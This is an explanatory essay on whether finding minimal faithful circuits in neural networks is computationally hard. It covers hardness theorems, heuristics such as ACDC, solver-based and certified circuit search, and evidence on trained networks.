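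One argument that the hardness theorems bind real work is that circuits fail to match the network outside the inputs used to find them. The efficient algorithm for quasi-minimal circuits covers only known inputs and cannot give a guarantee for all inputs. This explains well why nobody can certify a circuit on every input, but it explains less about the failures that matter most in practice. Researchers usually want a circuit to work on new sentences from the same task, which is a much weaker requirement than working on all possible inputs. An ordinary sampling problem, with too few or too similar test sentences, could cause the same failures.

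Another complaint is that circuits contain unnecessary parts, and the explanation fits this one well. In the six-node XOR network from the first section, a method that guaranteed only quasi-minimality could return any of the 16 faithful circuits, including the full network.

The same example helps explain the remaining complaint, that results vary greatly between tasks and settings. If many circuits satisfy the condition a method enforces, the order of deletion and the threshold determine which one it finds. But results would also vary if the network had several equally small circuits, so the variation does not show that a method has found a worse one.

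Adolfi and colleagues do not prove that ACDC returns quasi-minimal circuits, and it does not always do so. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a + b − c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, and that a, b and c are all 1 on the input of interest and 0 when ablated. The full network outputs 1. Suppose ACDC uses a change in this output as its measure and tests the components in the order a, b, c:

1. Removing a gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the output changes and ACDC keeps a.
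2. Removing b does the same, so ACDC keeps b.
3. Removing c gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the output is still 1 and ACDC deletes c.

ACDC returns the circuit {a, b}. Removing either component leaves a total of 1 and an output of 1, so the circuit has no breaking point. ACDC kept both because each was necessary while c was counteracting them.

A second pass would delete one of the two. In general, repeating the passes until no deletion is possible gives a locally minimal circuit, in which every component is a breaking point. This takes at most about n² tests for n components, so fast methods can guarantee more than quasi-minimality on known inputs. This weakens the label that Adolfi and colleagues give ACDC, but their broader claim still holds, because a locally minimal circuit can be much larger than the smallest one.

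### Their reply to the optimist

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier cases than the ones in the proofs, with internal structure that is "benevolent" to circuit discovery, and that general-purpose heuristics might then work well. But they say the empirical evidence to date "speaks against this".

Their example of helpful structure is redundancy. If a network has many circuits for the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one of them. But that circuit would be less informative, because the others are competing explanations and the researcher has no obvious reason to prefer the one the search returned.

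Adolfi and colleagues point to reports that heuristics give inconsistent results or return circuits that are unfaithful or have unnecessary parts. One paper they cite, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned the ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from the literature. The two synthetic circuits, which people had hard-coded, fitted the ideal well. The other four came from transformer models, and Adolfi and colleagues cite the paper's results as evidence of non-minimal circuits and of performance that varies widely between tasks.

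These reports show that the methods have faults, but they are weaker evidence that the instances are hard, because a fast method can also fail on an easy instance. Edge attribution patching gives both components of y = min(1, a + b) a score of zero, although checking four subsets would find the smallest circuit in that network. Showing that a trained network is a hard instance would require evidence that better methods also fail on it, or that any method of finding its circuit takes a great deal of computation. Adolfi and colleagues go further when they write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world complexity. A worst-case theorem alone gives no lower bound for any particular network, so this claim depends entirely on the experiments.

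Adolfi and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2024 and last revised it in April 2025, so "to date" does not cover relevance patching, Matryoshka attribution or JuntaLearner, which all came later.

### What the theorems cover

The theorems are about multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), with single neurons as the components. Transformers contain MLPs, so Adolfi and colleagues expect the results to bear on neuron-level searches in language models. The theorems do not model attention, however, and many of the searches in the previous section choose among attention heads, whole MLP blocks and the edges between them. A theorem about choosing neurons does not automatically apply to those choices, because the units are fewer and larger and their connections have a different form.

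The main definitions also require exact agreement, C(x) = M(x), and several of the proofs use networks whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. Agreement on a yes-or-no output is quite a loose requirement. In the triangle example, the full network's total of 2 and the circuit's total of 1 count as equal because both are positive. Practitioners usually compare continuous quantities such as the logit difference and accept some shortfall. None of the five approximations allows for this, since they relax the circuit's size or the algorithm's reliability but never the circuit's faithfulness. Adolfi and colleagues list approximate outputs as a direction for future work and note that moving from whole numbers to continuous ones makes some problems easy and leaves others hard.

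A tolerance alone would not remove the difficulty. If the clique network's output neuron loses its bias and its final step to 0 or 1, it counts the line neurons that are on. With the triangle graph, the full network then outputs 4, and an eight-neuron circuit can output 3, or 75%. With the square, no eight-neuron circuit gets above 2, or 50%. Deciding whether eight neurons can recover at least 75% of the output therefore still means deciding whether the graph has a triangle, and the same change works for any graph and any k. The problem might still become easy if one accepts a circuit that is both somewhat too large and somewhat unfaithful.

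Among the open cells in the table, the most relevant to practice is the subset-minimal circuit of any size. ACDC has no size limit either, so this is arguably the formal problem closest to what its users want from it. Adolfi and colleagues name the minimal sufficient circuit as something ACDC is unlikely to find, but their theorem covers only the version with a size limit. The limit can change which answers are acceptable. In the six-node XOR network, a limit of one node forces the search to find {v1}, whereas without a limit {v2, v4} is just as good an answer. Adolfi and colleagues do not show whether the problem without a limit is easy or hard, even for one input. They also leave open how well one can approximate the smallest subset-minimal circuit, and whether quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find when they have to work on all inputs.

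A LessWrong commenter objected, after what they called a very brief skim, that the problems Adolfi and colleagues study are so broad that something in them was bound to be hard. The results on small parameters answer part of this objection, because the hardness does not depend on deep networks, large circuits or extreme weights. But every parameter in these results measures a size, such as the number of layers or the largest weight. None describes how the weights were produced, and in the clique network a theorist chose every weight by hand.

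## The case that trained networks are not worst-case instances

The clique network from the last section outputs 1 when its input is 1 and 0 when its input is 0, so a single wire could replace all the neurons the theorist placed in between. Proponents of the second view of the puzzle doubt that training produces networks like this.

### Learned algorithms as a special class

Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher at Principles of Intelligence, makes this argument about detecting deception in AI systems, but it applies to any search inside a network. He accepts that weights can in principle hide a behaviour so well that no feasible inspection would find it, and he expects this to stay true of future architectures. But he disputes that training produces such weights. He thinks the algorithms that networks learn are special and "not-maximally-cryptographic", a phrase he admits is vague, though he thinks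 complexity theory could make some versions of it precise. He compares these algorithms with ordinary software. No method can prove facts about every possible program, yet engineers formally verify real ones, including versions of the Linux kernel. Vaintrob offers this as a plausible story to rebut a blanket objection to interpretability, and he gives none of his stories more than a 50% chance of being true.

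A network could contain a cryptographic computation, one whose output, like a good cipher's, looks random to anyone without the key. Training on examples would probably not find one, because if the examples do not reveal the key, gradient descent, which uses only examples, will not recover it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) reviews threshold networks, whose neurons output only 0 or 1, that are hard to learn under cryptographic assumptions. It suggests that practical learning may rely on structure these constructions lack.

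Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes, more specifically, that training searches for simple programs built from small reusable parts, and that it succeeds because real-world data has the same kind of structure. His clearest example is a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113 on about 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorises those pairs. After much more training, it switches to a method that places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles, and it then gets the unseen pairs right. Researchers found this method by inspecting the weights and confirmed it with ablations.

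Furman concedes that results this clean are very rare and that interpretability researchers cannot yet tell whether they are the rule or the exception. He suggests they may be rare because researchers are looking at the wrong level. Neuroscientists who probed the individual transistors of an old games chip would not find the program it runs. But if a network's program is not organised by neurons or attention heads, searching for circuits among them could be hard even if the program is simple.

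### What gradient descent cannot learn

Gradient descent provably cannot learn everything a network can express. The standard example is parity, where the target is whether an odd number of bits in a secret subset of the n input bits are 1. There are 2^n possible subsets, and a small tree of XOR gates can compute the parity of any one of them.

To learn the target, gradient descent needs a gradient that depends on which subset is the right one. Write the correct answer as y = 1 or −1, the network's output as f, and the loss as ½(y − f)². The gradient for a weight w is then the average over inputs of

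(f − y) · ∂f/∂w,

and only the part with y in it depends on the secret subset. On random inputs, different parities are completely uncorrelated with each other, so no single quantity can correlate strongly with many of them. The squares of its 2^n correlations add up to at most its own mean square. If ∂f/∂w never exceeds 1 in size, the part of the gradient that carries information about the subset therefore has a typical size of at most 2^(−n/2). For 100 bits that is about 10^−15, and the noise from using a finite batch of examples swamps it.

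*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) relies on the general version of this result, which Michael Kearns proved for every algorithm that learns only from averages over the data. Later work extended it to training on small batches, with limits on the batch size and the precision of the gradients.

Whether gradient descent can learn a function, though, does not determine how hard it is to find a circuit in a network that computes it. Gradient descent cannot learn parity, but a tree of XOR gates that computes it is easy to explain. The clique network computes a function that gradient descent would learn almost immediately, yet its smallest circuit is hard to find. Learnability theorems are about functions, while a circuit belongs to one particular set of weights, and many sets of weights compute the same function.

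The argument has to rest on where training starts and on the data, because gradient descent alone does not rule out worst-case networks. If training starts at the clique network's weights, the loss is already zero, so the weights never change.

Practitioners start training from random weights, but random problems are not always easy. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) studies the binary perceptron, a single layer of weights that are each 1 or −1. The paper argues that in large networks of this general kind, it can typically be hard to find a collision, meaning two different sets of weights that produce matching labels for every point in a random dataset. Its evidence includes experiments in which a family of message-passing algorithms failed well short of the predicted limit. Finding collisions is a different problem from circuit discovery, and the data here has no structure,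 but the result is evidence against assuming that typical problems are easy.

The training data also matters. Furman describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained the same image classifier on real labels and on randomly assigned ones. The network fitted both almost perfectly. It could fit the random labels only by memorising them, and there is no reason to expect a tidy circuit in a network that has memorised noise. So gradient descent does not guarantee structure, and the case that trained networks are not worst-case instances depends on the further premise that real tasks supply it.

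In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Vaintrob, try to describe the structure that would be needed. They borrow the idea of separation of scales from physics, which lets an engineer predict how a bridge bends without tracking its crystals. In a network, it would mean that once the coarse features are known, changing only the fine details cannot move a chosen output by more than some small amount ε. This would greatly help circuit search by ruling out cases like the six-node XOR network, where individually important components cancel. The work is still a research programme, and the group calls the property non-trivial and expects to establish it first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

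### The SAT precedent

The best-known reason for optimism is the success of SAT solvers. Although SAT is NP-complete, these programs routinely solve formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables that come from checking chip designs and software. The same programs can fail on a random formula with a thousand variables, so the industrial formulas must have some property that the random ones lack.

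One candidate is a small backdoor set, a handful of variables that, once given values, let a simple, fast procedure settle the rest of the formula. If a formula with a million variables has a known backdoor of 20 variables, a solver needs at most 2^20 (about a million) quick checks. Another candidate is community structure, in which variables form clusters with many links inside them and few between them, much as the parts of a chip do.

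Neither clusters nor small backdoors fully explain the solvers' success. Industrial formulas tend to have clear clusters, and solvers tend to be faster on formulas that have them. But combining several hard random formulas that share no variables produces a formula with perfect clusters that is at least as hard as its hardest piece. A small backdoor shows that a fast route exists, but not why a solver would find it without a list of the backdoor variables, and finding the smallest backdoor is itself a hard problem in general.

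A problem can be hard in the worst case and routine in practice for decades without an agreed explanation. This does not settle whether circuit discovery is another such problem. Engineers deliberately build chips out of modules, so the clusters in their formulas are unsurprising, but nobody designs the internal structure that a network learns.

### The training precedent

Training is a closer comparison. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden threshold neurons and one output neuron can classify a given set of examples correctly. For networks of ReLU neurons, the kind in Adolfi and colleagues' theorems, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That is at least as hard as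 any problem in NP. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) traces this type of hardness to multiplying an unknown weight by an activation. Every network does this, so practitioners have not avoided the theorem's conditions by leaving that operation out.

Practitioners have avoided the hardness of training partly by solving an easier problem. Blum and Rivest's problem allows only two hidden neurons. With a hidden neuron for every positive example, the problem becomes trivial, because each neuron can recognise one example and the output neuron can fire when any of them does. Practitioners do not use that many, but they do use networks much larger than the task needs. Similarly, circuit discovery becomes easier if one accepts a circuit larger than the smallest one, and Adolfi and colleagues believe the heuristics do this. The training precedent therefore supports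 their view about as well as it supports the view that trained networks are not worst-case instances.

Furman and colleagues examine how hard and easy cases can exist in one model. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node of a tree combines the vectors from the nodes below it with a map that is linear in each vector separately. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for the bits 0 and 1, a node can act as any two-input logic gate. These networks can therefore express parity, but gradient descent fails to learn it for the same reason it fails in ordinary networks.

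Gradient descent can get stuck at a local minimum, a point where no small step lowers the loss. Furman and colleagues prove that if such a point is also minimum-norm, meaning its weights are as small as they can be without changing the function, its loss is zero. This holds for every target the network can express, including the hard ones. From any other point with nonzero loss, a path that never goes uphill leads to a lower loss.

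They suggest that the trouble comes from very flat saddle points instead. If every weight in the parity network is ½, the output is (½, ½) for every input, which amounts to a coin toss. A path to a better solution exists, but within a small distance d of this point the loss can fall by at most a constant times d^(n/2 + 1). With 64 inputs and d = 0.1, that is a constant times 10^−33, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

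Worst-case hardness and a well-behaved loss can therefore coexist, at least in this model. Furman and colleagues do not prove that typical targets are easy, and their result about local minima needs several assumptions, including a tree-shaped network and a target that the network can express exactly. They also conclude that the well-behaved loss cannot explain why practical targets are learnable, since parity has the same well-behaved loss as every other target. Likewise, if P ≠ NP, any explanation of why a fast method finds the smallest circuits in trained networks must rely on a property that the clique network lacks. Few layers, small weights and a small circuit are not enough, because the clique network has all three.

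### Cheap to find and cheap to explain

Another version of the argument is that training a large network takes a lot of compute but is feasible, so perhaps a feasible process can also explain the result. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has based much of its research on a hope of this kind. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* conjectures that finding an explanation of a model's behaviour takes no more compute than finding and running the model, so that one could learn the explanation and the model in parallel.

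An explanation can be larger than the model it explains, so the conjecture does not follow simply from explanations being small. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. The rules fit in about 200 bits, but the explanation of some regularity in the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC's answer is that a pattern can cause a common regularity only if it often arises by chance, as gliders do, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation will also find such patterns. ARC described the conjecture as plausible, with no strong argument for it in the worst case and no compelling counterexample.

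Even if the conjecture is true, it would not make circuits easy to find. ARC's explanations could have as many parameters as the model itself, and they need not be understandable to people. ARC expects human-understandable explanations to be much harder to find.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a researcher who left ARC in January 2025, explains why the computation used to train a model may not limit the computation needed to explain it. Its example is a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting these facts. A procedure that looks for the simplest account of both would have to rediscover gravity, which could take arbitrarily more computation than training did. Finding the smallest circuit is a similar problem. Gradient descent adjusts weights to lower the loss without identifying the smallest part of the network that could do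 the job alone, so finding that part takes additional computation.

An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now hopes to learn one explanation for the whole network during training, with roughly as many parameters as the network, and to handle unstructured details with extra computation when someone asks a question. This may well avoid the gravity problem, but it does so by giving up the small explanation of a single behaviour that circuit researchers want, and by drawing on the training run, which most circuit searches don't use because they start from the finished weights.

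A network can also learn a useful computation that makes it hard to find an exact circuit. Suppose part of a network multiplies two whole numbers, and a later neuron fires only if the product is one particular 600-digit number N. A circuit that has to match the network on all inputs can leave out that neuron only if no allowed pair of numbers multiplies to N. If the first number has to lie between 2 and some limit, checking this means deciding whether N has a factor in that range. No fast general method for doing so is known, and one would also make it possible to factor large numbers quickly. The difficulty disappears if the circuit only has to match the network on a sample of inputs, since the neuron would almost certainly not fire on any of them.

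### Answers that nobody can check

SAT solvers earned their reputation on answers that people can check. To check a satisfying assignment, one substitutes it into the formula. One can likewise check the result of training by testing the network on new examples. Part of a claim about a circuit can also be checked, since running the circuit shows whether it is faithful on the inputs in question.

The other half of the claim, that no smaller circuit would do, has no comparable test. Finding a smaller faithful circuit would refute it, but failing to find one proves very little. The heuristics' success is therefore weaker evidence that the instances are easy. A researcher who finds a faithful circuit of 26 heads cannot tell from its faithfulness whether the search solved the hard problem of finding the smallest circuit or returned one twice the necessary size.

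Researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is minimal. Suppose the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. If removing a set of components from the full network breaks faithfulness, then every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from that set. Five such sets, no two of which share a component, would prove that every faithful circuit has at least five components. Hadad and colleagues use a similar link between circuits and what they call blocking subgraphs to obtain minimality guarantees on standard vision models with a neural network verifier.

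The proof fails when the test is not monotone. For example, in the six-node XOR network, removing v1 alone breaks the full network, yet {v2, v4} is faithful even though it excludes v1.

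## The case for changing the question

The hardness theorems rule out efficient algorithms for particular questions, such as finding the smallest faithful circuit or one that matches the network on every possible input. Some researchers therefore ask easier questions that they can answer with a proof, accepting a weaker kind of minimality or a guarantee that covers only a limited set of inputs.

### Finding one breaking point

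The least demanding target is a quasi-minimal circuit, which only has to be faithful and have one known breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues find one with a binary search over how much of the network to ablate:

1. Put the n components in any order, for example by an attribution score.
2. Call the full network circuit 0, and let circuit k be the network without the first k components. Circuit 0 is faithful. Circuit n is empty, and the method assumes that it is unfaithful.
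3. Test the circuit halfway between the two. If it is faithful, it replaces circuit 0 as the faithful end of the range. If not, it replaces circuit n as the unfaithful end.
4. Repeat until the two ends are neighbours. They differ by a single component, which is the breaking point. Return the faithful one.

Each test halves the range, so the search needs about log₂ n tests. It needs 8 for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and 15 for the model's 32,491 edges, whereas ACDC may test every edge. The first circuit in the sequence is faithful and the last is not, so there must be a switch somewhere between them. Each halving keeps a switch inside the range, so the search needs no assumption about the circuits in between.

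The six-node XOR network from the first section shows how little this guarantees. If the search removes nodes in the order v1 to v6, it first tests the network without v1, v2 and v3, which fails because it always outputs 0. It then tests the network without v1, which also fails, so it stops and returns the full network, with v1 as the breaking point. In the reverse order, it returns {v1, v2, v3}, with v3 as the breaking point.

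The breaking point supports one exact causal claim, that the behaviour depends on this component when the rest of the circuit is running and everything else is ablated. That gives a researcher a place to start, but the claim is about the circuit and may not hold for the network. In the second run, v3 is necessary only to cancel v2, and the circuit {v1} produces the behaviour without either.

The search is more useful if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components never breaks faithfulness. Once one circuit in the sequence fails, all the later ones then fail too, so the sequence switches from faithful to unfaithful only once. If the order runs from the lowest attribution score to the highest, the search returns the smallest faithful circuit made up of the top-scoring components. Every faithful circuit inside that one also contains its breaking point.

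### Handing the search to a solver

Another option is to keep asking for the smallest circuit and use software built for hard problems. Because the one-input problem is in NP, it translates efficiently into SAT. It also translates into integer programming, which looks for whole numbers that satisfy linear constraints and minimize some total. Both have solvers that engineers have improved for decades.

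The clique network with the triangle ABC and the extra line CD makes a small example. Give each point neuron and each line neuron a variable that is 1 if the circuit keeps it and 0 if not. A line neuron is on only if both its points are present, so the constraints for AB are

AB ≤ A and AB ≤ B,

with similar pairs for the other three lines. The output neuron needs at least three lines, so

AB + BC + CA + CD ≥ 3.

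The solver then minimises the sum of all eight variables. The minimum is 6, one for each of the triangle's three points and three lines. Adding the input and output neurons gives the eight-neuron circuit found earlier.

A trained network needs more variables because each neuron's activation depends on which earlier neurons the circuit keeps. Each neuron also needs a yes-or-no variable for whether its total input is above zero, since its output follows a different straight line on each side. Covering a fixed list of network inputs means repeating the constraints for each one while sharing the variables that record which neurons to keep.

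If the solver finishes, it has also shown that no smaller circuit exists, which heuristics do not check. The worst-case theorems still apply, so it may not finish. The work of Adolfi and colleagues is purely theoretical, so it gives no evidence of how large a network a solver could handle. Transformers are also difficult because attention multiplies activations together, which linear constraints cannot express exactly.

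The framework in Somani's *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a behaviour, a finite set of inputs and a projection onto candidate tokens (the words or word fragments that the model might output next). It extracts a circuit for the task and then uses a solver to check stated properties of the circuit, such as whether particular edges are necessary. The solver therefore does not have to search for the smallest circuit.

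Guaranteeing that a circuit is faithful can take little compute when the set of inputs is finite. For example, a sentence template filled with two different names from a list of 100 has 9,900 versions, and running the circuit on all of them shows whether it is faithful on that template. Solvers become useful when there are too many inputs to run.

### Certifying a whole region

Enumeration is infeasible for images because every pixel can change by a tiny amount. Hadad and colleagues look for circuits that agree with the network across a continuous region around each chosen image. The region contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a radius ε. A circuit is faithful if its score for the correct class stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's score everywhere in the region.

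To see why a few test images are not enough, suppose that a network computes

f(x) = x + 4 · max(0, x − 1),

and a proposed circuit keeps only the first term. At x = 1 both give exactly 1, because the omitted neuron is silent there. At x = 1.1 the network gives 1.5 and the circuit gives 1.1. If δ is 0.2, the circuit passes on the sample x = 1 and fails on the region from 0.9 to 1.1.

A neural network verifier takes a single network, a region of inputs and a description of an unacceptable output. It proves that no input in the region produces such an output, reports that one does, or runs out of time. A faithfulness claim compares two networks, so Hadad and colleagues join them into one. They place a copy of the full network beside the original and feed both from the same input layer. In the copy, they fix every component outside the circuit to a constant. An output of the joined network is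 unacceptable if the two scores differ by more than δ.

Sharing the input layer matters because it ensures that the comparison uses the same image for the network and the circuit. In the example, the network's output ranges from 0.9 to 1.5 and the circuit's from 0.9 to 1.1. These ranges alone would allow a difference as large as 0.6, but the true maximum is 0.4.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes upper and lower limits on the neurons' activations across the region. If these limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, such as a particular neuron being on or off, and bounds each case separately.

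In a second version of the joined network, the circuit runs on the original image, while each component outside it takes the value it would have in the full network on some other image in the region. The verifier checks all such images, so the certificate does not depend on choosing zero or the mean as the ablation value.

Verification of this kind is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Certified search therefore moves some of the difficulty from choosing components to testing them, and it is practical only if verifiers are fast on the networks people care about. It too depends on trained networks not being worst-case instances.

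### When greedy deletion is enough

A certificate of faithfulness does not show that a circuit is small, so Hadad and colleagues also use monotonicity. Greedy deletion goes through the components once and removes each one if the remaining circuit still passes the test. If the test is monotone, the final circuit is subset-minimal.

To prove this, let C be the final circuit, and suppose a smaller faithful circuit D lies inside it. Pick a component c that is in C but not in D. The algorithm tested c and kept it, so the circuit at that point was unfaithful without c. But that circuit without c still contained D, because the algorithm only removes components and D is part of C. Since D is faithful and the test is monotone, the circuit without c must have been faithful, which is a contradiction.

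A subset-minimal circuit is easy to find when the test is monotone and quick to run, because the algorithm needs only one test per component. Adolfi and colleagues left open whether finding one is easy for tests in general, with no limit on circuit size. The smallest circuit is still hard to find, even with a monotone test. The clique network has such a test, because all its connections have positive weights and adding neurons can never switch the output off. If greedy deletion starts with the line AB, it removes AB, because the three remaining lines keep the output on. It must then keep BC, CA and CD, along with all four points, and it ends with nine neurons. If it starts with CD, it finds the triangle and ends with eight. Both circuits are subset-minimal, and choosing an order that always leads to the smallest circuit is as hard as finding cliques.

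Ordinary patching does not give a monotone test, because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. The section on hardness described a network that outputs 1 if a + b − c is at least 1, where a, b and c are all 1 and ablation sets them to 0. The circuit {a} is faithful, but adding c lowers the total to 0 and breaks it. Mean ablation has the same problem whenever components push in opposite directions, as they do in some real networks. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name. If a circuit matches the full network's logit difference, adding another name mover without the heads that oppose it can therefore make the circuit overshoot.

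Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotone under two conditions. First, the test must require agreement on every input in the region, whatever values the ablated components take from inputs in a second region at least as large as the first. Second, the possible activations must be "closed under concatenation", meaning that if some components' values come from one input and the rest from another, a single input in the second region must produce that exact mixture. Adding a component to the circuit then limits it to the value it takes on the current input, rather than any value it could take. The smaller circuit has already passed with that value, so the larger one passes too.

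The mixing condition is very hard to satisfy. In a plain layered network, the first layer's values determine the value of every neuron in the second layer. First-layer values from image A, combined with a second-layer neuron's value from image B, can therefore match a real run only if that neuron has the same value on both images. If every neuron counts as a component, the condition holds only when no neuron beyond the first layer varies over the region. Hadad and colleagues do not report checking the condition for their networks. In their runs, no circuit was smaller than a lower bound on circuit size that is valid for monotone tests. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the tests were monotone.

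A stricter test avoids the problem. Each component has an interval wide enough to contain its value for any mixture of earlier values within their own intervals. The circuit must tolerate every combination of values from the ablated components' intervals. When a component joins the circuit, its value still lies inside its interval, which the test already covered, so the test is monotone. However, the intervals tend to widen with depth, so a circuit may have to keep much more of the network to pass.

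### What the certificates cost

Hadad and colleagues tried greedy deletion on four small vision networks, each trained on a different dataset: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and TaxiNet (synthetic runway images, from which the network predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft). The components were neurons in the MNIST network. In the other three, they were convolutional filters, each of which detects a small pattern anywhere in an image.

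There were at least 100 runs per dataset, each using three images. One version of the algorithm tested faithfulness only on the three images, with zero ablation. The other used the same ablation but had the verifier certify agreement across the regions around the images. Hadad and colleagues then ran the verifier on the first version's circuits to see how many stayed faithful over the same regions. The table gives average circuit sizes and running times.

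| Dataset | Components in network | Sampled circuit: size | Certified circuit: size | Sampled circuit: time | Certified circuit: time | Sampled circuits that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min | 46.5% |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min | 9.5% |

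(One of the paper's tables gives 31 components for MNIST, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

All the certified circuits held across the region because the algorithm accepted a deletion only if it passed the verifier. The sampled version had no such requirement, so its low scores show how poorly agreement on three images extends to the worst nearby image. They are weaker evidence of how well a sampling method could do. A stronger baseline would have tested each deletion on many altered images, including some that an attack algorithm generated to break the circuit. That might have closed part of the gap with a fraction of the computation that verification requires.

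The paper's introduction also claims that even infinitesimal changes to the input break sampled circuits. This cannot be true of a circuit that passes with any margin, because the outputs of both the circuit and the network change continuously with the input. Smaller changes also broke fewer circuits on CIFAR-10, where 73.7% of sampled circuits held at a radius of 0.007, compared with 46.5% at 0.015, which is still an almost invisible change.

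The certified circuits were 2% to 26% larger than the sampled ones, but the difference depends heavily on the radius and the measure. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average certified circuit from 15.8 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network, and no sampled circuit held. When the test instead required the correct class to keep half its original margin over the runner-up, 73% of sampled circuits held. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified ones. A guarantee over a wide radius can therefore require a much larger circuit, which is less useful because circuits are valued for being small.

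The two kinds of circuit also overlap a good deal. At a radius of 0.005 on MNIST, the certified circuit contained, on average, 2.6 neurons that the sampled one lacked, while the sampled circuit contained only 0.7 that the certified one lacked. The main fault of sampling was therefore that it left out neurons that matter on nearby images.

Certifying against changes in the ablation values gave a similar result. Over the region of possible replacement values, 38% to 58% of the zero-ablation circuits and 33% to 63% of the mean-ablation circuits held. These percentages exclude the 31% of final checks on CIFAR-10 in which the verifier ran out of time. On MNIST the certified circuits were smaller, at 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation, probably because values from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros do. The certified runs took 3 to 90 minutes.

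These certificates cover only faithfulness. The runs in the table used zero ablation, which does not give a monotone test, so the circuits are not guaranteed to be subset-minimal. Time limits can also leave unnecessary components in a circuit, because if the verifier times out on a deletion, the component must stay for the certificate to remain valid. On CIFAR-10, the average run spent about 41 seconds per filter with a limit of 45 seconds per query, so timeouts may have been common. Only a smaller experiment, on 50 single images from MNIST, met both the input and ablation-value requirements of the monotonicity result. In that experiment, the quasi-minimal search was the fastest method but stopped at larger circuits than greedy deletion.

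### Which inputs a guarantee should cover

How useful a guarantee is depends on which inputs it covers, and covering more is not always better. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies the related problem of deciding which parts of its input a fixed system can do without. In one example, a digit classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce all of its predictions. Reproducing its predictions on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs took 15. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that match on the original 11 blocks but get different predictions.

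Many of those 4.3 billion combinations look nothing like a digit, so someone who only wants to understand how the classifier reads digits may prefer the answer of 11, while someone who has to guarantee its behaviour on anything a user might send needs the answer of 15. The same choice arises with circuits, especially under the mixing condition for monotone tests, which covers combinations of activations that may never occur together.

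Simas also proves that checking a single deletion over a whole domain is coNP-complete when a compact logical circuit defines the system, so finding a counterexample is as hard as any problem in NP. The digit classifier avoids this difficulty because it is a decision tree. Each leaf covers a box of allowed input values and gives one prediction, so one can check pairs of leaves instead of billions of inputs. If two leaves with different predictions overlap on all the blocks one plans to keep, the deletion fails. Simas notes that when nobody supplies such structure, finding and validating it is extra work.

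Certified circuit search cannot yet handle language models. The networks in Hadad and colleagues' experiments had 8 to 72 components. According to their review of the field, the leading verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. GPT-2 small, the smallest language model that circuit researchers commonly use, has more than 100 million parameters. A region of small changes is also less natural for text than for images, because most points near a word's embedding do not represent any word.

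Hadad and colleagues mention statistical guarantees as future work, but a simple version already applies to language models. If a circuit passes on all 300 sentences drawn at random from a stated distribution, and none of them were used to choose the circuit, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of the sentences in that distribution. This test takes 300 runs each of the circuit and the model, and it works at any scale. It does not identify any other sentences on which the circuit fails, and these could well be the unusual ones that a safety researcher most wants to understand.

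## Do the heuristics find faithful circuits?

Researchers can test whether a circuit is faithful on a set of inputs by running it, so they have plenty of evidence on whether the heuristics work. The earliest evidence came from cases where they already knew, or believed they knew, the right circuit.

### Recovering known circuits

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small reads a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit number above 32. The circuit found by hand contains five types of component. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five types.

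Agreement with a hand-made circuit is good evidence only if that circuit is right. Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, avoids this problem because the program determines which edges matter. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on two Tracr networks, one that reverses a sequence and one that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. The method recovered both circuits exactly. But compiled networks are tiny and neatly laid out, so they are probably much easier to search than trained ones.

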